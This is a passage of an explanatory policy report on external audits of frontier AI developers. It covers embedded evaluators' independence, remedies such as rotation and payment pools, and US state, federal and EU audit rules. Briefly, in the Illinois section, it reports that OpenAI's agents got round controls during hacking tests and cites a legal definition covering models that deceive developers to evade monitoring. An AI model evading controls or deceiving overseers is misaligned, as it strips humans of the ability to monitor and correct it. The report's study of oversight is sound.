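Raji and colleagues use "external oversight" to mean oversight by people with no direct employment or contractual ties to the company. None of the embedded assessors meets this definition, because they all work under agreements with their hosts. They are still separate organisations, and METR has been willing to criticise a company it works with. It concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its main argument.

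Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Both give outsiders a place to work on site and access to documents. But a bank examiner works for the government, so a bank that dislikes the examiner's conclusions can't end the examination. Anthropic invited METR voluntarily and could presumably end the arrangement.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

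These are good reasons to doubt METR's independence, but Gyges's conclusion is too strong. An assessor who can publish a damaging report provides some check on the company, even if they can't make it act on the report. Gyges also wrote in September, before Anthropic published terms that give up a veto.

Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a leading model supplier. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them.

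Goodfire is the least like an auditor. Its main readers are OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal speaks well of Goodfire, but few assessors could ignore the prospect of a lucrative buyout by the company they were examining.

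OpenAI's programme has disappointed people who took Altman's promise of employee-level access literally. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought it fell far short. Mowshowitz agrees, although he welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. By 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Apollo Research was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps so much that the assessors could not determine whether its models might act against users. Apollo Research's freedom to say this publicly has some value, but it could not make OpenAI widen the access again.

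### How to reduce the dependence

Most proposed remedies address one or two kinds of dependence, so a company could adopt several remedies and still control its auditor through the kinds they don't address.

Developers could pay into a common fund whose managers would choose and pay the auditors. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord paid $1 million a year, the low end of what Brundage and colleagues estimate for an AAL-2 audit, the fund would have $6 million a year, which these companies could easily afford. The hard part would be deciding who runs the fund, because if the developers appointed its managers, the auditors would again depend on the companies they audit.

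**Appointment by the board.** Even without a fund, a company can have its board, rather than its executives, choose the auditor. The US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, makes the audit committee of a listed company's board responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the outside auditor. Northmoor's board could do the same next week. Its directors might still prefer a favorable report, but they are less likely than the head of product to care about this month's launch.

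**Rotation.** The same Act bars an audit firm's lead partner from running a company's audit for more than five years in a row. Rotation limits friendships between auditors and the company, and brings in someone who questions existing practices. It also loses knowledge, which is a serious drawback when an auditor has spent months learning how a developer trains its models. Because so few organisations are qualified, rotating the people who lead an assessment is more realistic than rotating the organisations.

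Brundage and colleagues want people to observe a cooling-off period before moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. A former Northmoor engineer shouldn't audit a filter they built last spring, and an auditor who expects to join Northmoor next spring shouldn't audit the company at all. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

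**Standard terms.** Evaluators negotiate separate contracts, and the public rarely sees the terms. A company can ask three evaluators what they would want to examine and hire the one that asks to examine the least. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent this, along with compulsory disclosure of financial relationships. Standard terms could also set the maximum delay and the grounds for redaction, so that Transluce wouldn't have to negotiate them with a company many times its size.

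**Accreditation.** The White House accord calls for outside auditors or evaluators but doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs Schellman, an audit firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms. But the gap she describes is real, and it means two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One useful test she suggests is whether the evaluator helped design the controls it is judging. Brundage and colleagues want accreditation with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialities, which would suit a field where one organisation understands biological risks and another understands company boards.

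Accreditation shows that an auditor was competent when they qualified. In American finance, the PCAOB also inspects audit firms' work and can discipline them, and the SEC oversees the PCAOB. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit for AI, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation and would need final government approval for its standards. Its inspectors could repeat part of an audit, as the engineers did in Gujarat. Several people who signed the proposal work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce. They have an interest in a larger market for audits, though their own work would also be inspected under the proposal.

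*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that a fixed auditing standard would soon be out of date and could do harm by making weak audits look credible. It proposes a permanent board that would keep revising how auditors should work and involve the people whom AI affects. The proposal draws on practice in aviation, nuclear energy, finance and pharmaceuticals. The paper also argues that standards led by the industry itself lack credibility. Such a board would mainly address the scope and method of audits. It wouldn't stop Northmoor from dropping an auditor for applying the method rigorously, so it would complement an overseer or a payment pool rather than replace either.

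Some of the rules may come from state law instead, including California's auditor registry and Illinois's audit duty.

### Cost, scarce expertise and leaks

Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers but a stronger one for other companies. An AAL-1 audit, at $300,000 to $600,000, could exceed a small company's entire safety budget. Desai warns that if assurance is too expensive for smaller firms, it will leave gaps across the market. A pool could charge companies based on revenue, and the rules could require less of those whose models are far from the frontier.

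The shortage of experts is harder to fix with money, at least quickly. The people best able to assess a frontier model have often worked at a frontier developer or could easily get a job at one. A two-year cooling-off period would disqualify many of them, and strict rules about friendships might disqualify most of the rest. For now, it makes sense to bar financial interests outright but allow social ties, provided that auditors disclose them and don't assess their friends' work. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors form consortia when no single organisation has all the skills. For instance, a financial audit firm with strong conflict-of-interest rules could lead an assessment and bring in technical specialists.

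Developers worry most about leaks. An auditor with access to several companies could carry one company's methods to another, even by accident, and a small non-profit might be easier to break into than a large AI company. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use publicly available models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody accessed sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

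Precautions against leaks can reduce an auditor's independence. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion included having company staff watch embedded teams and barring evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. An engineer would probably say less about a manager's shortcuts with a company observer in the room. An auditor who can serve only one developer would lose all their auditing work if that developer dropped them, and a payment pool is meant to remove that dependence.

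Some precautions do less damage to the auditor's independence. Keeping sensitive material on the company's premises protects its secrets, though the company may be able to see what the auditor searches for. Northmoor could let the auditor keep encrypted notes on a separate machine and have a security firm that both sides trust check only what leaves the building. It could allow private interviews but ban recordings. The auditing organisation could serve several developers, with each auditor working at only one at a time and waiting before starting at the next. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers under controlled terms, as Brundage and colleagues point out, so developers have plenty of contracts to copy.

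## What do current laws and commitments require of companies and of auditors?

Six companies have made commitments to the US government, three American states regulate frontier developers, and the European Union regulates both general-purpose models and products that use AI. All of these laws and commitments call for companies to organise themselves to manage risk, but they differ on whether an outsider has to check. Only Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor, starting in 2028.

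Suppose Northmoor has yearly revenue of $800 million, trains its models with enough computing power to count as a frontier developer under all of these laws, and sells in America and Europe.

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, although the White House now lists SpaceX in place of xAI, for which Elon Musk signed. The accord is two pages long and has four layers, according to Mascellino.

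1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
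4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

This is close to the Three Lines Model with an outsider added. The first layer covers training as well as deployment, so it should apply to a research model like the one in the Hugging Face incident. The third layer is looser because the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", which lets a company hire testers instead of an auditor.

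The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the six companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each company will also "aim" to have its independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

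The order of these deadlines is awkward. A company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor would use as criteria. The board committee would first meet 31 days after the deadline for hiring the auditor. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even their most basic audit takes weeks to a few months, so the directors will probably hear only from the company's own staff at that meeting. They could still use it to decide what the auditor should examine.

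The White House statement also created some confusion about the auditor's job. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the companies' promise to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Under the accord, the first layer monitors models, and the auditor assesses whether that monitoring works. An auditor who also did the monitoring would have to judge their own work.

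A company that breaks these promises faces no penalty. Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The White House can still summon the companies and ask what they have done, as it did in December. That makes it a forum in Bovens's sense, but the companies risk only embarrassment and political displeasure. Customers have less power than the White House to hold the companies to account, because under the four layers the auditor's report goes to the board committee and the companies promise nothing to anyone outside. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration is considering this.

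### Illinois and the yearly audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 in early July 2026, making Illinois the third state to regulate frontier developers, after California and New York. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's yearly audit requirement as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. The House voted 110 to 0 for the bill, and the Senate voted 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

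The enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, so Northmoor qualifies.

From January 2028, a large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as an unsupervised cyberattack. The framework must describe how the company sets danger thresholds, protects unreleased model weights, manages risks from models it uses internally and makes sure its staff follow the framework.

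The Act also requires a large developer to give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and to update the person who made the report every month on its response. The developer must share these reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, though it need not share a report with any officer or director whom the report accuses. Northmoor, whose board now hears only about requests for exceptions, would also have to tell the board about an engineer's warning.

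#### What the auditor examines

From 2028, a large developer must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with "the requirements of this Section". That section covers the framework, the reports a company publishes with each new model, the summaries of internal-use risk it sends to the state (usually every three months), and a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor could therefore correctly report that Northmoor had substantially complied even if Northmoor had hidden an incident from the state, unless the company's own framework promised to report incidents.

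This is a compliance audit rather than an adequacy audit. The Act requires Northmoor to describe how it sets its thresholds but not to set them at a safe level, so a company with a threshold of 60 cyberattack tasks could pass. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including how it designates and empowers the senior people responsible. If Northmoor's safety officer reported to the head of product, a careful auditor would have to mention it, and that could be the most useful finding in the report.

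The audit might have little to do with an event like the Hugging Face break-in. The Act's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents got round controls during hacking tests, so lawyers could argue about whether each of these conditions was met.

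#### Who audits, and what they see

The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's results.

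These rules are weaker on appointment than on payment. Northmoor chooses its auditor and may replace it the next year. The Act does not require auditor rotation, payment from a common pool, or a cooling-off period before auditors can take jobs at Northmoor. Auditors are therefore still under pressure to keep their client, as they were in Gujarat's old system.

The Act gives auditors stronger access rights than most of the contracts that embedded assessors have negotiated. The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. The company may require the auditor to read material on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor who can't copy a sign-off record will find it harder to defend a finding six months later, so "restrictions on note taking" could cause disputes.

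Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. The report must list the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kinds of information they saw. The company may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can.

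The auditor has no stated right to tell readers that a redaction is unjustified, as METR does at Anthropic. State officials may not be able to check whether redactions are justified either, because if they ask for the report, the company must give them access "with redactions". But the Act also exempts any unredacted audit report that officials hold from public-records requests, so its drafters seem to have expected that officials would sometimes get one.

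The Act requires companies to retain an auditor every year but sets no deadline for the audit, so the first published reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

#### The penalties

A company that skips the audit, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue. For Northmoor, $1 million is about 0.13% of a year's revenue. Brundage and colleagues think an AAL-2 audit also costs roughly $1 million, so skipping the audit in the first year might cost no more than having it. A public lawsuit by the state would probably worry Northmoor's directors more than the fine.

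Illinois would let a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document, if the state's emergency management agency has designated it as at least substantially equivalent to the state's requirements on incident reporting, independent audits and other matters. The White House accord would be unlikely to qualify as it stands, but a federal statute based on it could if it added incident reporting.

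### Rules for developers and auditors in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's main law on frontier AI, was the model for much of the Illinois Act. It requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million per violation. But Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires an audit comparable to the one in Illinois. Under the California law, Northmoor would have to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but no outsider would routinely check that description against its change files.

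In September 2026, California added two laws about auditors. Accounts of one of them, SB 813, differ because legislators rewrote it several times. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an early version would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by models that a private body had certified. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators first dropped the legal protection, then a proposed state commission on AI safety. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) still describes the commission in its summary, although the final text on the same page doesn't include it.

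Under the final text, California's Government Operations Agency will designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". By January 2028, the agency must publish the criteria for choosing them and the procedures for removing them, after consulting working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. The organizations may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but not fees that depend on the results.

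The Act explicitly allows developers to build and sell AI in California without an audit. The designated auditing organisations must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, governance and funding, but they don't have to report what they found at the companies they assessed. Northmoor could therefore ignore the scheme, or use a designated auditor to impress an insurer and keep the report private.

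The second law, AB 1405, does bind auditors. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the same agency to open a public registry by January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit examines the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. It would include a check of whether Northmoor followed its safety framework, but probably not a test of how well its model writes malicious code.

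Registered auditors must meet several rules on independence:

- They may not audit systems or controls that they helped design or run.
- They may not assign someone who, within the past 12 months, had a significant role at the company in the work under audit.
- Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on the audit.

An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after finishing the audit. The final version dropped this restriction, so an auditor could start talking to the company's recruiters within days of delivering a favourable report. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards.

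The rules on reports are better. In each report, the auditor must state what they didn't assess and any material gaps in the evidence or access, and suggest how to fix each deficiency where appropriate. If an auditor at Northmoor never got the server records, they would have to disclose that in the report. But the auditor gives the report to the company, which has no duty under AB 1405 to publish it.

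To register, auditors mainly have to describe their services, standards and qualifications. Registration doesn't test their skill, and the state must publish a notice that it doesn't endorse anyone on the list. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors who break the rules once it has given them a chance to respond.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York considered mandatory audits but dropped them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments in March 2026. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the final Act omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. It still requires safety plans, transparency reports and incident reports within 72 hours.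 The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no section heading for audits.

New York's law is distinctive in having a standing regulator, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will oversee the law from January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority broad. Large developers must file disclosure statements with the office and pay towards its costs. BillTrack50 (2026) lists the same maximum penalties as in Illinois.

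New York's financial department supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience examining companies' internal operations. If it examined AI developers the same way, New York might learn more about them than Illinois does from redacted audit reports. The amended Act doesn't guarantee this, since the office mostly receives documents that the companies have written about themselves.

### When may a company assess itself under EU law?

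The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats certain uses of AI as high-risk. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The provider also needs a quality management system that sets out what managers and other staff are responsible for.

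Article 43 determines who does the assessment, which depends on what the system is for.

- **Most of the listed uses**, including hiring, credit scoring and education, need no outside body. The provider checks its own quality system, documentation and development process, then signs a declaration that the system conforms.
- **Biometric systems**, such as remote face recognition, may follow the same route only if the provider has fully applied official European standards or specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise, the provider needs a "notified body", an organisation that national authorities have approved to carry out such assessments.
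- **Products that other EU laws already regulate**, such as medical devices, go through the assessment those laws prescribe. If the medical device rules require a notified body, that body also checks the AI requirements.

If Northmoor sold a tool for ranking job applicants, it could assess the tool itself, with no outside review required before employers used it, but software that diagnosed tumours would usually need an outside assessment by a notified body. This difference has more to do with the EU's existing product laws than with how much harm the software could do, since a biased hiring tool can affect far more people than a specialised medical device.

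ISO would call the provider's self-assessment a first-party audit. The provider has a reason to do the assessment properly, because authorities can later demand the documentation and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But a regulator that checks only after a complaint will rarely find a problem that nobody outside the company has noticed.

A notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for the listed uses and five for regulated products. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, regardless of who did the first one. A system that keeps learning doesn't need a new assessment for changes the provider planned and documented at the start. With 2,000 changes a year, Northmoor would need someone to decide which are substantial, and an outside body could usefully test that internal control.

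These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, because the technical standards weren't ready. The proposal mainly changed when providers must do the assessment, rather than who does it, and it left hiring tools under self-assessment. A provider planning an assessment should take its date from the current consolidated text of the Act rather than the 2024 version.

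### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The developer of a model that poses systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act itself doesn't require an outside audit.

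The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with these rules. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

The Code's safety and security chapter has the most detailed internal governance requirements of all these regimes. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and assuring the board or a similar independent body that the process is adequate. A head of internal audit could do the last job, supported by an internal audit function or its equivalent. Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money and information. Under these requirements, at least one person at Northmoor would be responsible for telling the board if the safety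 officer was signing forms without reading them.

The Code also asks signatories to have qualified independent external evaluators test their models, in addition to their own tests. A signatory may go without them if, for the risk in question, the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that has already been through the process. The only other exception is when the company can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. In that case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

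Both exceptions are reasonable but easy to abuse. Bringing in outside evaluators every time Northmoor fixed a minor fault would be wasteful. But Northmoor itself decides whether the new model is similarly safe, and may use the same hazard tests that missed the danger in the old one. A company could also offer terms that no good evaluator would accept, then report that it had searched and found nobody. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, should ask to see the terms the company offered as well as the advertisement.

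These outside evaluators test models, but the Code doesn't require them to audit whether Northmoor kept to its framework. Northmoor assesses this itself and gives its framework and model reports to the AI Office, while the public gets summaries at most. The European Commission can also evaluate models directly and, since August 2026, can fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of turnover under the Act. For Northmoor, 3% would be $24 million, eight times the largest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

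### Self-policing or mandated audits?

The Trump administration prefers self-policing. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. This approach is faster. The accord's signatories have about three months from signing to hire their auditors, whereas Illinois gave its developers almost 18 months. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which they can revise quickly if a new risk appears. Amending a statute takes much longer, and a rule that made sense for this year's models could create needless work in two years.

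Companies also worry about having to follow different rules in every state. Levi and colleagues see the Illinois Act as part of an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard. The second view seems right for frameworks and transparency reports. The audit is the main exception, but a developer audited under the Illinois Act can show the same report in the other two states, so the audit adds a cost without forcing the company to operate differently in each state.

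The main problem with self-policing is that a company can stop when it becomes expensive. Northmoor would find it much easier to welcome an auditor in a quiet month than just after a rival released a better model. Anthropic's reason for not promising to pause alone is also a good argument for a rule that binds every developer. The accord is also voluntary, so it does nothing about the companies that never signed it.

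Supporters of mandated audits also doubt that people should rely on companies' own claims about safety. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois Act as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. To support SB 813, the California State Senate cited figures showing that nearly six in ten Americans lack confidence that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly, and that two-thirds have little or no confidence that the federal government will regulate it effectively. Distrust of both companies and government makes an independent auditor attractive, although it isn't evidence that audits work. Lawmakers have previously required outside audits of hiring tools in New York City and of large online platforms in the EU.

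The most awkward complaint about the Illinois Act is that it depends on a profession that doesn't exist yet. The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" comes from accountancy, where it means rules that practitioners know and inspectors enforce, and frontier AI has no comparable rules. California's criteria for expert auditors are due on the day the Illinois duty begins, and its registry may open a year later.

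The complaint is fair, but it applies even more to the accord, which asks six companies to hire auditors by the end of this month without defining who qualifies. Illinois at least gives audit firms time to recruit people, and the prospect of paying clients gives them a reason to. Accenture and Anthropic's plan to invest in evaluation suggests this is already happening. The profession might take much longer to develop if no company had to hire auditors.

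The greater danger is that firms fill the gap with poor audits. A consultancy with two borrowed safety experts could meet the wording of the Illinois Act, check that Northmoor's forms had signatures and report substantial compliance. Illinois could reduce this risk before 2028 by copying California's requirement that auditors disclose what they couldn't assess, and by accepting that the first reports will give only limited assurance. It could also adopt the EU Code's exception for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator, provided that the state rather than the company decides whether the search was genuine. The public would learn more from a developer's honest statement that it found no competent auditor than from a clean report by an auditor who didn't understand the model.

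The table compares what each regime requires.

| Regime | Duties inside the company | Outside check | Criteria | Who sees the result | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Controls, a team that checks them and an independent board committee | External auditor or evaluator, hired by 31 December 2026 | No common criteria yet; minimum internal standards due by 31 January 2027 | The board committee | No penalty |
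| Illinois SB 315 | Safety framework and an anonymous reporting channel | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | The Act's framework and transparency section, including the company's own framework | The public and the state, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework | None required | The Act and the company's own framework | The public sees the framework and model reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
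| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | None for developers | Voluntary use of designated auditors; auditors of state-law compliance must register from 2029 | Recognised industry standards, where they exist | The audited company | The auditor can lose its designation or registration |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Safety plan and disclosure statement | No audit; a state office oversees the law | The Act and the company's own plan | The state office, and the public through transparency reports | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
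| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Quality management system with assigned responsibilities | None for most listed uses; a notified body for some biometric systems and regulated products | The Act's requirements and European standards | Authorities on request; customers see the declaration or certificate | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU Code of Practice, general-purpose models | Assigned responsibility for oversight, management, support and assurance | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | The Code and the developer's own framework | The AI Office; the public gets summaries at most | Fines under the Act of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

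## What happens after an audit finds a fault?

From 2028, Illinois will require Northmoor to hire an auditor every year. Suppose the first auditor reads 200 of the company's 2,000 change files and finds 12 in which the safety officer signed after the change had gone live. Preventing more late signatures takes remediation, which means correcting the fault and checking that the correction worked. The auditor can report the fault, but only people inside Northmoor can order remediation.

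### From draft report to retest

The auditor first sends Northmoor a draft that lists the 12 changes. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, but no undue influence over the conclusions. Northmoor shows that three of the signatures look late only because the form and the release tool use different time zones. The auditor confirms this from the server records and removes those three changes from the list. Northmoor also asks the auditor to call the other nine "administrative delays" rather than breaches of the release rule. The auditor should refuse, because this would change the conclusion without correcting a fact. It should also keep both drafts so that an inspector can later see what changed.

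Nine late signatures in 200 files is 4.5%, which suggests about 90 over the whole year, though allowing for chance in the sample, the true number could be from about 40 to 170. Some changes may have gone live with bad test results, and Northmoor's release tool still lets engineers publish a change that nobody has signed. A sensible plan would treat these two problems separately.

| Problem | Owner | Deadline | Retest |
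|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe changes may be live | Safety officer, who finds every late signature among the 2,000 changes and rereads the test results | Two weeks | Internal audit judges a sample of the same results without seeing the officer's decisions |
| The tool releases unsigned changes | Head of engineering, who makes the tool reject them | 30 days, with a manual check until then | Internal audit tries to release an unsigned dummy change, then checks every release for three months |

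The owner has to be someone who can make the correction. The safety officer would be a poor choice for the second problem because the engineers control the tool. Someone else should do the retest, and part of it has to wait until the new control has been in use for a while. Three months would give the internal auditors about 500 changes, and they could check them all rather than a sample because a computer can compare the dates.

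The auditors should also check whether the correction has moved the problem elsewhere. If the tool rejects unsigned changes, engineers in a hurry may use an emergency override, or press the safety officer to sign without reading. In either case, the late signatures would disappear but the releases would be no safer. The auditors could look for this by counting overrides and checking how long the officer had each form open.

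If the head of engineering misses the deadline, the head of internal audit should tell the board committee. The committee can grant more time in writing, halt releases or give the job to someone else. The outside auditor should repeat any uncorrected finding in the next report and say how long Northmoor has known about it, because a customer should worry more about a fault known for 14 months than about one discovered last week.

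Raji and colleagues count what happens after an audit as one of five basic parts of an audit system's design, and warn that companies could ignore the results. If a company chooses and pays its auditor, sets the scope and has few duties afterwards, they think the audit may work no better than the company auditing itself. Illinois will require auditors to describe material breaches and recommend improvements where applicable, but Northmoor could still decline to follow a recommendation.

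### Who receives the report?

The same nine late signatures could lead to very different outcomes, depending on who reads about them.

| Recipient | What might happen | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Management only | The head of engineering fixes the tool within a week | The head of product postpones the work until after a launch, and nobody else finds out |
| The board | The committee sets deadlines and asks why the safety officer couldn't stop the releases | Directors accept a manager's word that the work is done and never ask for a retest |
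| A regulator | Officials demand the records, fine the company and check again later | Officials lack the expertise or take a year to act |
| The public | The hospital asks for proof of the correction before it renews its contract | Readers overlook a dull finding, or Northmoor advertises only the favourable parts |

A law can combine these routes. In a July 2026 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by two members of Congress. Under the draft, licensed auditors would assess large frontier developers twice a year. A federal centre would review the results, refer matters to the Attorney General for enforcement, and publish summaries that combine findings from different audits. The government could then punish Northmoor for ignoring the auditor without publishing Northmoor's weaknesses. But a hospital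 reading the summary might not be able to tell whether Northmoor was one of the companies with a problem.

### Naming companies in public

Some early evidence about publication comes from Gender Shades, the outside audit of facial analysis software. In May 2017, its researchers tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify a face as male or female. They used photographs of members of parliament, chosen to include more women and more people with darker skin than earlier test sets did. In December, they sent the companies the results without naming any of them. They published the names the following February.

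*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades hadn't covered. The "gap" below is the difference, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Named in Gender Shades? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
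| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three companies named in the audit released new versions within seven months. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Naming several competitors at once probably helped, since each company could lose customers to a rival that fixed its product first.

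In 2018, Amazon and Kairos performed roughly as the named companies had a year earlier. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that being named made a difference. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may also have been improving. The researchers didn't choose at random which companies to name, and the comparison included only five. The named companies also got their results privately before publication, so some of their improvement may have come from learning about the fault rather than from embarrassment.

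IBM's response also shows why an outsider should do the retest. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the results with a confidence score of at least 99%. A retest should use the same measure as the original finding, because otherwise a company can report a lower error rate for an unchanged product.

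A correction can also cause new harm. IBM built a more diverse collection of faces to address the problem, but took the photographs from Flickr without the consent of the people in them. An auditor who remeasured only the error rates would have missed this.

### Which audits have had consequences?

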